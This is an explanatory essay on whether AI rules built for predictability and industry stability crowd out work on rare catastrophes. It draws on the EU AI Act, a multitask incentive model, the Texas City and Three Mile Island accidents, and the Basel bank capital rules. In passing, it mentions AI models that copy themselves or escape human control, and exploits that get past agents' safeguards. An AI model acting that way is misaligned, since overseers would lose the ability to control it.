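# Do AI rules designed for incumbent stability make catastrophic risks harder to address?

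## What the question asks and how it can be tested

AI regulation is the law and official guidance that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with ordinary commercial matters, such as which documents a developer must keep and which authority inspects them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers have also tried to cover catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of control over AI systems. Experts usually judge such harm unlikely in any one year. Some critics think the commercial rules hinder efforts to address catastrophic risk.

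In its strongest form, the claim is that rules which keep the AI industry orderly make a catastrophe more likely than having no rules would. A developer employs a limited number of people who understand how a model might help someone build a weapon, or how it might escape its owner's control. While the law has these people documenting frequent, well-understood faults, they are not looking for the rare fault that kills thousands. This is called crowding out, which means that a rule's demands reduce the effort or attention given to a danger the rule does not measure. Meanwhile, the regulator sees complete paperwork and becomes less vigilant. The incumbents (large, established developers) can afford the paperwork more easily than their rivals can, so they grow more secure and perhaps more careless.

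Several published works make versions of this argument. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that compliance can rise while harm moves elsewhere or out of sight, but bases this on the general behaviour of complex systems, not on AI companies' records. The forum essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* applies the worry to human extinction. One of its precedents is a US environmental law that, as enforced, has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but lacks them for many similar renewable projects. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the creator of a general-purpose AI, for the specialists who adapt it, or for both. They conclude that a weak standard can backfire, though their model shows only that a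 rule could do harm, not that any rule has done so.

Two groups criticise AI rules from opposite directions. Safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want stronger safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote in reply to the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation against extinction risk already know it can stifle progress or end in regulatory capture. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard most AI-specific regulation as harmful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects one argument on their side, that a country which slows down gives up its strategic position while rivals use its safety research for free. Scientists also disagree about the risk. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing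 Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI poses existential risks, while Yann LeCun thinks the idea ridiculous.

### Three aims that travel together

"Incumbent stability" is a loose phrase for three separate things that rule-makers want.

Predictability means that a company can tell in advance what the law will require of it, and when. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that regulation can support long-term investment by providing predictability, but that badly designed rules can entrench incumbents. Legal certainty is a recurring theme of the EU's AI Act. According to its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon's *EU UK AI Navigator*, diverging national rules may leave companies less certain about what the law requires.

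Balance between large and small firms means that a duty a large firm can meet should not put a start-up out of business. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, opened a simplified quality-management procedure to all small and medium-sized enterprises, where previously only the very smallest could use it.

Manageability means that a regulator with limited staff can check whether companies comply. Hadfield calls the underlying need legibility, a term from the political scientist James Scott. It means that a state has to be able to see something before it can govern it. Hadfield therefore wants developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose what they know about the risks.

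Any of these could make catastrophic risks harder or easier to address. A predictable rule may become outdated, but it also lets developers plan safety work years ahead. Relief for small firms may allow a dangerous small developer to avoid needed oversight, or it may free a small firm's engineers to work on safety. The duty that is easiest to check may not be the most useful, but a regulator that knows which models exist at least has somewhere to start when one goes wrong.

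Hardly any law gives incumbent stability as its purpose. The European Commission's *Article 1* page lists the AI Act's aims: a better-functioning internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation, particularly in smaller firms. But an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* traces the Commission's turn to binding law partly to civil society organisations that demanded mandatory duties and partly to companies that wanted legal certainty. A rule can protect or distract incumbents without anyone having planned it, so intentions settle little, and the evidence has to come from how the rule works and what happens afterwards.

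### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, where goods and services move freely between member states. According to *Recital 1* (recitals are the numbered reasons that open an EU law), member states may not put further restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them. A government that found the Act too weak on catastrophic risks would therefore have little room to add its own rules.

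The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A system is something a person can use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Its maker's duties depend mostly on how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from minimal risk up to nine banned practices such as social scoring. High-risk uses, the level just below the bans, include exam marking, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

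A general-purpose model is a trained network that can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for treating the model separately from those systems. Duties begin when a developer places the model on the market, meaning when it first makes the model available in the EU. Before then, a model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping falls outside the definition.

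The most demanding duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this category, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics take it out of the category.

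The threshold serves all three design aims. A developer can calculate it beforehand, it leaves nearly all small firms alone, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check it. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) says around twenty-five models were above the threshold in 2025, and objects that computation is a poor measure of danger because a smaller model inside critical infrastructure could pose a systemic risk while a larger one might pose none.

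The law covers catastrophic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. It also lists discrimination and disinformation, which are far more frequent. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Since EU lawmakers did include catastrophic risks, the crowding-out claim has to be about where the effort goes once all these risks are on one list.

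### Safe parts and a safe whole

Bank regulators distinguish two approaches to a related problem. Microprudential regulation aims to keep each bank sound on its own, while macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system from failing at once. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared the banks in an economy to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor worries equally about the worst losses on each security and ignores the correlations between them, while a macroprudential supervisor worries about the worst losses on the whole portfolio, which depend heavily on whether the securities fall together.

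Keeping individual banks safe can conflict with keeping the financial system stable. A bank that sells assets when risk rises is being prudent, but if every bank does it, prices drop and they may all end up worse off. Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, likened purely microprudential rules, which focus on the safety of individual banks, to a single speed limit for trucks and cars regardless of traffic.

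Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, classes most current work on advanced AI as microprudential, because tests and company safety policies deal with one model or one release at a time. But a trick that gets past the safeguards of one developer's AI agent may also work on similar agents elsewhere before any single company's internal review catches up. The comparison with banks has limits, and "systemic risk" means different things in finance and in the AI Act. Carey explains that in finance it means failure that cascades through the ties between institutions, while the European Commission's questions and answers define it under the AI Act as large-scale harm from the most advanced models. One model could cause such harm with no other developer involved.

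### Why rare catastrophes are hard to regulate

A regulator of car brakes can learn from thousands of accidents, but there are few or no past cases of catastrophes that would happen once in centuries, if ever. Most of the people harmed would be neither the developer nor its customers, so the developer's own losses understate the damage. Successful prevention is also hard to detect, because most years would pass without a catastrophe anyway.

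Some invented figures make the difficulty concrete.

| | Frequent small harm | Rare vast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 50 incidents a year | 1 chance in 1,000 each year |
| Loss per incident | €2 million | €100 billion |
| Average yearly loss | €100 million | €100 million |
| Likely record after ten years | About 500 incidents | 99% chance of none |
| Same, if a rule halves the frequency | About 250 incidents | 99.5% chance of none |

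The two harms cost the same on average, so halving either one saves the same amount. A regulator who halves the small harm can point to 250 incidents that did not occur, but one who halves the vast harm has no visible result. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000. A company with €10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss from the catastrophe is €10 million a year, and other people bear the remaining €90 million.

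Supervisors have their own reasons to attend to the left-hand column. Borio remarked in 2003 that any bank failure, however unimportant for the economy, could seriously damage a supervisor's reputation. But public attention does not always push supervisors that way. Carvão and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, observe that salience leads regulators to overreact in some areas and neglect others, and vivid stories about killer AI are highly salient.

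### What would count as evidence

The crowding-out claim can easily become so broad that it condemns every rule, so testing it requires observations that could count against it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, saw this problem in criticism of two US state bills on AI safety. It said that objections about vague terms and under-resourced enforcers were not exactly wrong, but could easily become objections to any law.

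These would support it:

- After a rule takes effect, developers put fewer people, testing hours or computers into rare dangers than before, and the drop is larger than at similar developers outside the rule.
- Work on dangers outside the rule's definitions shrinks as work on dangers inside them grows.
- Developers or regulators respond to new dangers more slowly than they used to, for example because a fix has to wait for a compliance review.

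And these would count against it:

- Companies begin work on rare dangers that they had neglected, or keep it going under competitive pressure that would otherwise have ended it.
- The rule's definitions bring in a danger that companies had been ignoring.
- Warnings reach people who can act on them sooner than before.

A gap in a rule's coverage doesn't by itself show that the rule made a danger harder to address, because the danger would be uncovered without the rule too. There must also be evidence that the rule drew people away from working on that danger. Spending totals are not much help either, because compliance that adds little to costs could still take up most of the time of the few people whose work matters. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post, disputes an estimate that the safety rules under discussion in the US add only 1–2% to developers' costs, arguing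 that the figure holds only if compliance work stays strictly separate from everything else.

Several existing studies nearly meet these tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from developers' benchmarks and found that questions about bias and false statements dominate at the expense of other critical risks. But the Code of Practice was only about a month old, so it is very unlikely to have caused the imbalance. The study also found that public benchmarks alone cannot supply the evidence the Code requires, which suggests that the Code works against this imbalance. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high in effort and low in impact, as the critics would expect. But the study leaves open what those practitioners would otherwise have done with the time, and it acknowledges that outsiders need evidence to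 oversee self-interested companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt procedures that change nothing, but it also reports that the prospect of scrutiny often leads companies to formalise their practices.

A test of crowding out also requires evidence of what companies were doing before the rule, since a rule cannot displace work that nobody was doing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples of such research included frequent, minor failures such as biased decisions. The paper takes this as a sign that companies especially neglect catastrophic risks. That may well be right, but the survey recorded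 what experts thought the priorities should be, not what companies were doing.

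## How documented duties can displace work on rare disasters

When an inspector can check one part of a job but not another, people tend to put their effort into the part the inspector can check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard economic model of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They argue that many employers pay a flat wage, even when they could measure output and pay for it, because most jobs have several parts and paying for one draws attention away from the others.

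Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

### A model of divided effort

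In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the burden of that effort depends on how much goes to each one. The employer can measure some of the tasks, often imprecisely, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for what it measures. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome, and complements if it makes the other less so.

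Suppose the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all. The best rate of pay for the first task is then:

B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 and B2 are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. C12 is how much a unit of one task adds to the cost of the next unit of the other, and C22 is how fast the second task's own cost rises. If the tasks are substitutes, C12 is positive and the best rate is below B1. That rate can even be zero, meaning the employer should pay nothing extra for work that is useful and easy to measure.

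The model applies to regulated companies only by analogy. A regulator sets duties and fines instead of wages, and a company can hire more people, which a single worker can't do. But the arithmetic carries over. Say a firm puts effort e1 into documented duties and e2 into finding rare failures. Each unit of e1 brings a reward b, such as avoided fines or permission to sell. Each unit of e2 brings g, which stands for the firm's own reasons to look for rare failures, including the losses it would avoid. The effort costs the firm:

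½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

Here k lies between −1 and 1 and does the job of C12. The firm does best when b = e1 + k·e2 and g = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two together gives:

e2 = (g − k·b) / (1 − k²)

In the table, g stays at 1 and b rises from 1 to 1.6, as it might if a regulator increased the fine for incomplete paperwork.

| | Documented duties (e1) | Finding rare failures (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 1.47 | 0.67 → 0.27 |
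| k = 0 (no interaction) | 1.00 → 1.60 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| k = −0.5 (complements) | 2.00 → 2.80 | 2.00 → 2.40 |

With k at 0.5, the firm's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.73, but its work on rare failures falls by 60%. The firm could still truthfully report record spending on safety. If b reached 2, it would stop looking for rare failures. The regulator could also keep b at 1.6 and restore work on rare failures (e2) to 0.67 by raising g to 1.3, for instance through greater liability for disasters.

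Whether the regulator should raise b also depends on k. Suppose a unit of documentation is worth 1 to society and a unit of work on rare failures is worth 3, but the firm takes only 1 of that 3 into account. The best b is 1 − k × (3 − 1), which is 0 when k is 0.5 and 2 when k is −0.5. A documentation duty that does harm in one firm may therefore justify a larger reward in another.

Scarce staff make k positive, because specialists who have to work on a model's technical file have less time to look for dangerous failures. Hiring lowers k, but slowly if the skill is rare. Shared tests and records make k negative. A rare failure might first show up in the log of odd results that an engineer has to keep, and equipment that a firm buys for compulsory tests can also run unusual ones.

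Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which the worker's cost depends only on total effort, which corresponds to k = 1. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. A bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to neglect care entirely, so a flat fee is better. Another remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. An AI developer could likewise separate its compliance staff from the people who look for dangerous failures, but the two groups may then stop reading each other's records.

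### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance, and for over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid escaped through relief valves into a disposal drum, shot out of the top of the drum's open stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire.

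BP then appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The Panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many. BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. The Panel found that BP mistook its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

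The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigated the explosion, reported that in July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP chief executive that their injury rate was the best ever. They had a plan to improve compliance with workplace safety rules but no plan for process safety, which was deteriorating. The official injury rate leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. There had been 23 deaths at the refinery in the previous 30 years.

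The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety in the United States, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. The CSB, an official investigator, concluded that this had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. This is evidence of crowding out, although it concerns the regulator's attention more than the company's.

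Some evidence suggests that BP's staff were also stretched. The Baker Panel found that head office had overloaded refinery personnel with initiatives, and that this "may have undermined" process safety. It also reproduced an internal audit from November 2004, which reported that new initiatives were squeezing limited resources and gave a new company driving standard as its example. This comes close to a positive k, since a standard for a frequent and easily counted harm was competing for scarce resources. But the standard was BP's own, and neither the audit nor the Panel measured how much process safety work it displaced.

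The injury rate probably did more damage by making managers think that rare failures needed little work. In the worked example, this lowers g. When k is 0, e2 equals g, so a firm that halves its estimate of g also halves its search for rare failures, even with no conflict over staff. Hiring more compliance officers would not correct that mistake. Bank regulators' risk weights, which set how much capital each kind of asset requires, can mislead in a similar way.

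Texas City also shows that shared records help only if somebody uses them. According to BP's investigation, which the Baker Panel cites, an environmental assessment had ranked the disposal drums second among the site's concerns. In 2003 the refinery reviewed its 80 biggest accident risks and left the drums out. Staff also had what the CSB called a "check the box" mentality, completing paperwork for requirements they had not met. False paperwork takes little time away from other work, but it ruins compliance records that could have helped identify rare failures.

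Cost-cutting is a strong rival explanation. BP set targets to cut costs by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005. At Texas City, capital spending on safe operation and on compliance with health, safety and environmental law fell by 45% between 1998 and 1999, according to the CSB. If compliance had been displacing safety work, compliance spending should have risen. Instead, the company cut a budget that covered both. The central training department also shrank from 28 people to eight.

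OSHA already had a process safety standard that covered explosions, and after the accident it found 301 wilful violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million. In 1992, when Amoco owned the refinery, OSHA had cited a similar drum as unsafe but withdrew the citation in a settlement. So the refinery was breaking a rule about rare disasters, and the regulator had barely enforced it. The CSB's findings support the criticism that OSHA's interest in injury rates partly explains the weak enforcement, but they don't support the stronger claim that the refinery would have been safer without the rules.

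### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is harder to fit to the usual version of the claim. A potentially minor incident grew until it severely damaged a reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, found that regulators and the industry had looked for the worst possible equipment failures and studied a few dramatic ones at great length, such as a break in the huge pipe that carries a reactor's cooling water. They came to think that if they could control such large breaks, they didn't need to worry about analysing lesser accidents.

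A large break develops so fast that equipment has to respond automatically. Smaller faults can develop slowly, and then much depends on whether the operators understand what is happening, but at Three Mile Island they were confused. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that combinations of minor failures are also much more likely than the huge accidents that engineers had studied. Regulators had given little thought to the operators' role. One senior safety official testified that they had seen the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of the analysis seemed cautious.

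In this case the rules dealt mainly with the most spectacular accident and too little with a more ordinary route to disaster. This supports the general idea that rules narrow attention, but it also weakens the case for concentrating on the worst imaginable event as the remedy. An AI rule that covers only named catastrophes could fail in the same way if a catastrophe began with several small faults.

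The Kemeny Commission also criticised the quantity of regulation. It said that rules as "voluminous and complex" as those then in force could harm nuclear safety. Plant owners, their suppliers and the regulator all had to put immense effort into compliance, and people came to equate compliance with safety. In the model's terms, the effort suggests a positive k and the equation of compliance with safety suggests a lower g. But the Commission did not count the hours or say what engineers would otherwise have done with them, and it attributed part of the complacency to the many years without evidence of harm to the public, over which a belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction.

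A company can comply fully with training rules and still leave its operators unprepared for an accident. Time's *Energy* reported that the Commission found the plant owner's training programme met the regulator's standards, but that those standards were "shallow" and inadequate for the accident. Enforcing the same standards more strictly would not have improved the training.

Pigford, a member of the Commission, agreed in *Supplemental View* that small-break accidents needed more analysis and planning, but said that experts had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened. If so, the rules had not stopped researchers from finding the danger, and the failure came later, when the industry did not use the finding to change how it prepared its operators.

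### Aiming rules at rare accidents

The Kemeny Commission called for fundamental changes in the nuclear regulator's organisation, practices and, above all, attitudes. In the following years, the regulator required better operator training, reviews of control-room design, and emergency procedures based on the symptoms operators can see. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. These changes addressed the neglected human side of safety and also added to the rules. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for the record since 1979 to show how much safer each change made the plants.

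The response to Texas City shows how a regulator can redirect its attention. In 2007 the CSB recommended that OSHA identify and inspect the plants at greatest risk of catastrophe. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019), OSHA issued a revised inspection programme in January 2017 that covers every facility under its process safety standard. OSHA chooses sites using a federal register of plants with dangerous chemicals, industry codes for explosives makers, earlier process safety violations and the knowledge of its local offices, but not injury rates.

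OSHA also addressed its shortage of expertise by training 411 federal and 293 state staff in process safety. Inspection team leaders must now have completed three courses and taken part in six earlier process safety inspections. Inspectors who evaluate a company's whole programme need two courses and three earlier inspections, and those with less training and experience may check only certain parts of it. The CSB accepted this as an adequate response in September 2019. The 2017 programme came almost ten years after the recommendation, although OSHA ran narrower programmes for refineries and chemical plants in between.

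The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* recounts that a new standard in 2010 gave refineries and petrochemical plants four tiers of process safety indicators, two of them suitable for public reporting. BP began tracking fires, leaks and overdue equipment inspections. Overdue inspections are as easy to count as sprained ankles, and they are a much better indicator of the chance of an explosion. A regulator that finds a better indicator can therefore measure work on rare disasters and reward it directly.

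Some useful rules are simple. Everyone who died at Texas City was in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the disposal drum. A later industry standard bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. An inspector can enforce that with a map and a tape measure. Following such a rule in 2005 would probably have saved lives, even with the same bad gauges and complacent managers.

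The CSB documents changes in practice but gives no accident rates, so its evidence does not show whether disasters became rarer. In March 2025, only one of its 26 recommendations was still open. The CSB had asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganisations before carrying them out, and it still rated OSHA's response unacceptable. Cost-cutting had done much to weaken safety at Texas City.

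### Proxy compliance in AI

Recent work on AI describes how good paperwork and poor safety can occur together without either causing the other. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model of an AI vendor, a business customer and a regulator that needs evidence to punish the vendor. They define proxy compliance as a vendor meeting the visible requirement exactly but doing less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

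The vendor moves first, choosing how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer sees both choices, then decides whether to buy and how closely to monitor the product. More openness and more monitoring both make evidence of harm more likely to be found. Openness beyond what is needed to make the sale costs the vendor money and increases its expected penalties, so it offers only the minimum. Its spending on reducing harm depends on how likely a penalty is. A customer who would find it expensive to switch vendors can do little in response to evidence of harm and therefore monitors less, which weakens the vendor's reason to prevent harm.

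In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.37 when switching is very costly and nobody audits the vendor independently. It falls to 0.27 when switching becomes cheaper, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. They chose these numbers for illustration and have no data on real vendors. They also acknowledge that an audit can become a formality that companies adopt to look legitimate.

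The model offers little support for crowding out, because it assumes that the cost of openness and the cost of reducing harm are entirely separate (k = 0). In the model, a higher minimum for openness leads the vendor to reduce harm more, because the regulator gets more evidence. When the customer can't switch at all and there is no independent audit, doubling the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the vendor's harm reduction from 0.18 to 0.33.

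The result changes if documentation and safety work compete for staff. Burnat and Davidson do not include this conflict, but it can be added as an extra cost of k × openness × harm reduction, as in the earlier example. With k at 0.5, harm reduction is 0.08 when the minimum is 0.2, rises to about 0.15 when the minimum is 0.7, and falls to 0.13 when the minimum is 1. Early requirements help because the evidence they produce outweighs the staff time they use, but later ones begin to displace safety work. If real companies behave like this, the dispute over whether documentation helps or hurts is partly about how much of it there already is.

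The model also fits rare catastrophes badly. With the costs in the worked example, a vendor facing a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm would eliminate the risk, because the formula makes small probabilities very cheap to remove. In reality, the last unlikely failure may be the hardest to find. The vendor also pays a penalty only after harm occurs, and a company that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay.

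Burnat and Davidson suggest that researchers could test their predictions by counting safety engineers, tracking spending on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and comparing vendors' own performance figures with independent ones. They also suggest comparing sectors that adopt requirements at different times, though they warn that such sectors may differ in risk to begin with. To test for crowding out, researchers would also need to know how the safety engineers divide their hours, because a developer could double its safety staff after a new rule and still have fewer people looking for rare failures than before.

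## How bank capital rules missed the 2008 collapse

In the autumn of 2008, large banks in the United States and Europe failed or needed government rescues within weeks of one another. Most operated under the same international capital rules, and by those rules the banks that failed had looked about as safe as those that survived. The supervisors who wrote the rules shared some goals with today's AI lawmakers, notably equal treatment of competing firms and figures that officials could check and compare.

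At Texas City, a good injury rate hid a growing danger. Critics say the bank capital rules did something worse, by making it cheap for banks everywhere to take on the same risk as one another.

### Capital, leverage and risk weights

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Suppose a bank owns €100 of loans, funded with €92 from depositors and other lenders and €8 of capital. If the loans lose €5 of their value, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else, but if the loans lose €9, it can't. Leverage is assets divided by capital, here 12.5. Regulators usually divide capital by assets instead and call the result the leverage ratio, here 8%, so a low leverage ratio means the bank has little capital to absorb losses.

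The leverage ratio treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling restaurant alike. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, therefore gave each type of asset a risk weight in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as Basel I. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and held capital of at least 8% of the total. There were only five weights, from 0% to 100%. The committee wanted a sounder banking system and fairer competition between banks of different countries. It thought that weights allowed fairer comparisons than a plain leverage ratio and would not deter banks from holding low-risk assets.

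Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, because losses on them had been very low in most countries. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II, cut this to 35% and let credit ratings determine many of the other weights.

Ratings mattered most for securitised debt. In a securitisation, a bank pools loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The junior claims absorb losses first, so rating agencies often gave the senior claims their highest rating. The Basel Committee's *Second Working Paper on Securitisation* acknowledged that Basel I had "very little guidance" on these deals. US regulators made their own rule, which based capital requirements on ratings. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) puts the requirement for highly rated mortgage securities at $16 for every $1,000,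 which implies a risk weight of 20%.

The table shows the minimum capital for €100 of each asset, so each amount in euros is also the percentage loss on the asset that would wipe out that capital.

| €100 of | Basel I | Basel II, standard weights | Loss that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to unrated companies | 100% weight, €8.00 | 100% weight, €8.00 | 8% under both |
| Home mortgages | 50% weight, €4.00 | 35% weight, €2.80 | 4%, then 2.8% |
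| Top-rated mortgage securities | No single weight; €1.60 under the US rule | 20% weight, €1.60 | 1.6% under both |

Suppose three banks each hold €100 of just one of these assets, with the minimum capital Basel II requires. If every asset loses 2% of its value, the corporate lender still has €6 of its €8 in capital, the mortgage lender has €0.80 left, and the bank with the top-rated securities is insolvent.

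Only half of the required capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves, so the core capital behind €100 of top-rated securities could be as little as €0.80. The other half could include long-term debt, which absorbs losses only when a bank goes into liquidation.

The risk weights also affected what banks bought. A bank with €8 of capital could hold €100 of corporate loans or €500 of top-rated securities and report the same 8% risk-weighted capital ratio to its supervisor. Its leverage ratio would be 8% with the loans and 1.6% with the securities.

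### What the weights left out

None of these weights depended on who else held the asset. A bank needed €1.60 of capital for every €100 of top-rated mortgage securities, whether it was the only holder or one of a thousand. The weights therefore left out the correlations between banks that Borio wanted supervisors to watch.

In 1988 the Basel Committee discussed making banks subtract any holdings of other banks' capital from their own capital, since such holdings could quickly spread trouble from one bank to another. It decided against a general rule because it thought this could impede desirable changes in national banking systems, and left the choice to each country.

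The rules' reliance on credit ratings made the omission worse. In the 2000s, US lenders made many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, expecting that rising house prices would let the borrowers refinance. As Romano explains, securities backed by these loans got the same investment-grade ratings as those backed by sound mortgages. Banks therefore had to hold the same capital against both, but the riskier securities paid more.

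Banks' own models had a similar weakness. From 1996, the Basel rules let banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against their trading, and Basel II extended this to lending. In the Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, which banks fitted to perhaps 20 to 30 years of data on loans and often less than five years of data on markets. A supervisor could approve every bank's model and still not know how many banks would have to sell the same securities in a crisis.

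Basel II also gave banks that adopted the models a lower capital requirement, so the banks with the most elaborate measurements could hold the least capital. The Basel Committee wanted to encourage banks to move to the more advanced methods while keeping total capital in the banking system roughly the same.

### A warning in 2001

Seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, had objected to much of this while Basel II was still a draft. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts et al., 2001) criticised the draft's reliance on ratings and on value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. They pointed out that such a day comes about two and a half times a year, whereas the rules were meant to prevent banking crises, which are far rarer.

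Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the losses will be on the worst days. If a bank's value at risk is $1 million, its largest possible loss might be $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank could use options to shift its losses past the threshold, where the rule would not count them.

Daníelsson and colleagues' larger objection was that the models treated market risk like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. When prices fall, banks with similar models all try to sell, and their sales push prices down further. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as traders who had made the same bet all tried to get out. They also cited simulations in which value-at-risk rules caused a market collapse by stopping bolder firms from buying when cautious ones had to sell.

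Daníelsson and colleagues were right about the mechanism, and they published seven years before the collapse. But Basel II was just coming into force when the crisis began. The IMF (2008) described regulators around the world as still implementing it in June 2008, and US banks were only starting the transition. Its new models for lending can't have caused much of the build-up, though banks were already using the trading models. The 1998 episode also shows that traders can crowd into the same position without any rule encouraging them. Daníelsson and colleagues wanted better measures of extreme losses and more freedom for supervisors to act in a crisis, rather than an end to bank regulation.

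### Banks that failed together

Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that harmonised rules spread the crisis around the world. Banks had funded many of their mortgage securities with very short-term loans, some of which they had to renew daily. After US house prices began to fall in 2007, the lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing the loans. The banks then had to sell securities into a falling market. Other banks that held the same securities had to mark them down, and some of those banks had to sell as well.

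Her best evidence is that banks, on average, held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and that those securities made up a larger share of banks' holdings. The other investors did not get the Basel discount. Banks outside the United States were exposed too. In January 2007, they accounted for $412 billion of the $714 billion of dollar funding that commercial banks sponsored through asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt that often financed mortgage securities.

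Romano argues that the damage might have stayed largely in the United States if capital rules had differed from country to country. The Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015) quotes a shorter version of this argument from one of her lectures: "When regulation harmonizes, flawed policies can magnify systemic risk."

The comparison of investors is suggestive but does not rule out other causes. Some banks also created mortgage securities and held them until they found buyers, so part of their holdings was unsold inventory. Romano accepts that banks may copy one another without encouragement from regulators. A manager who loses money along with everyone else is harder to blame, and a government is more likely to rescue banks when many are in trouble than when only one is. But she argues that the risk weights directed banks toward the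 same assets by showing them all which ones required the least capital.

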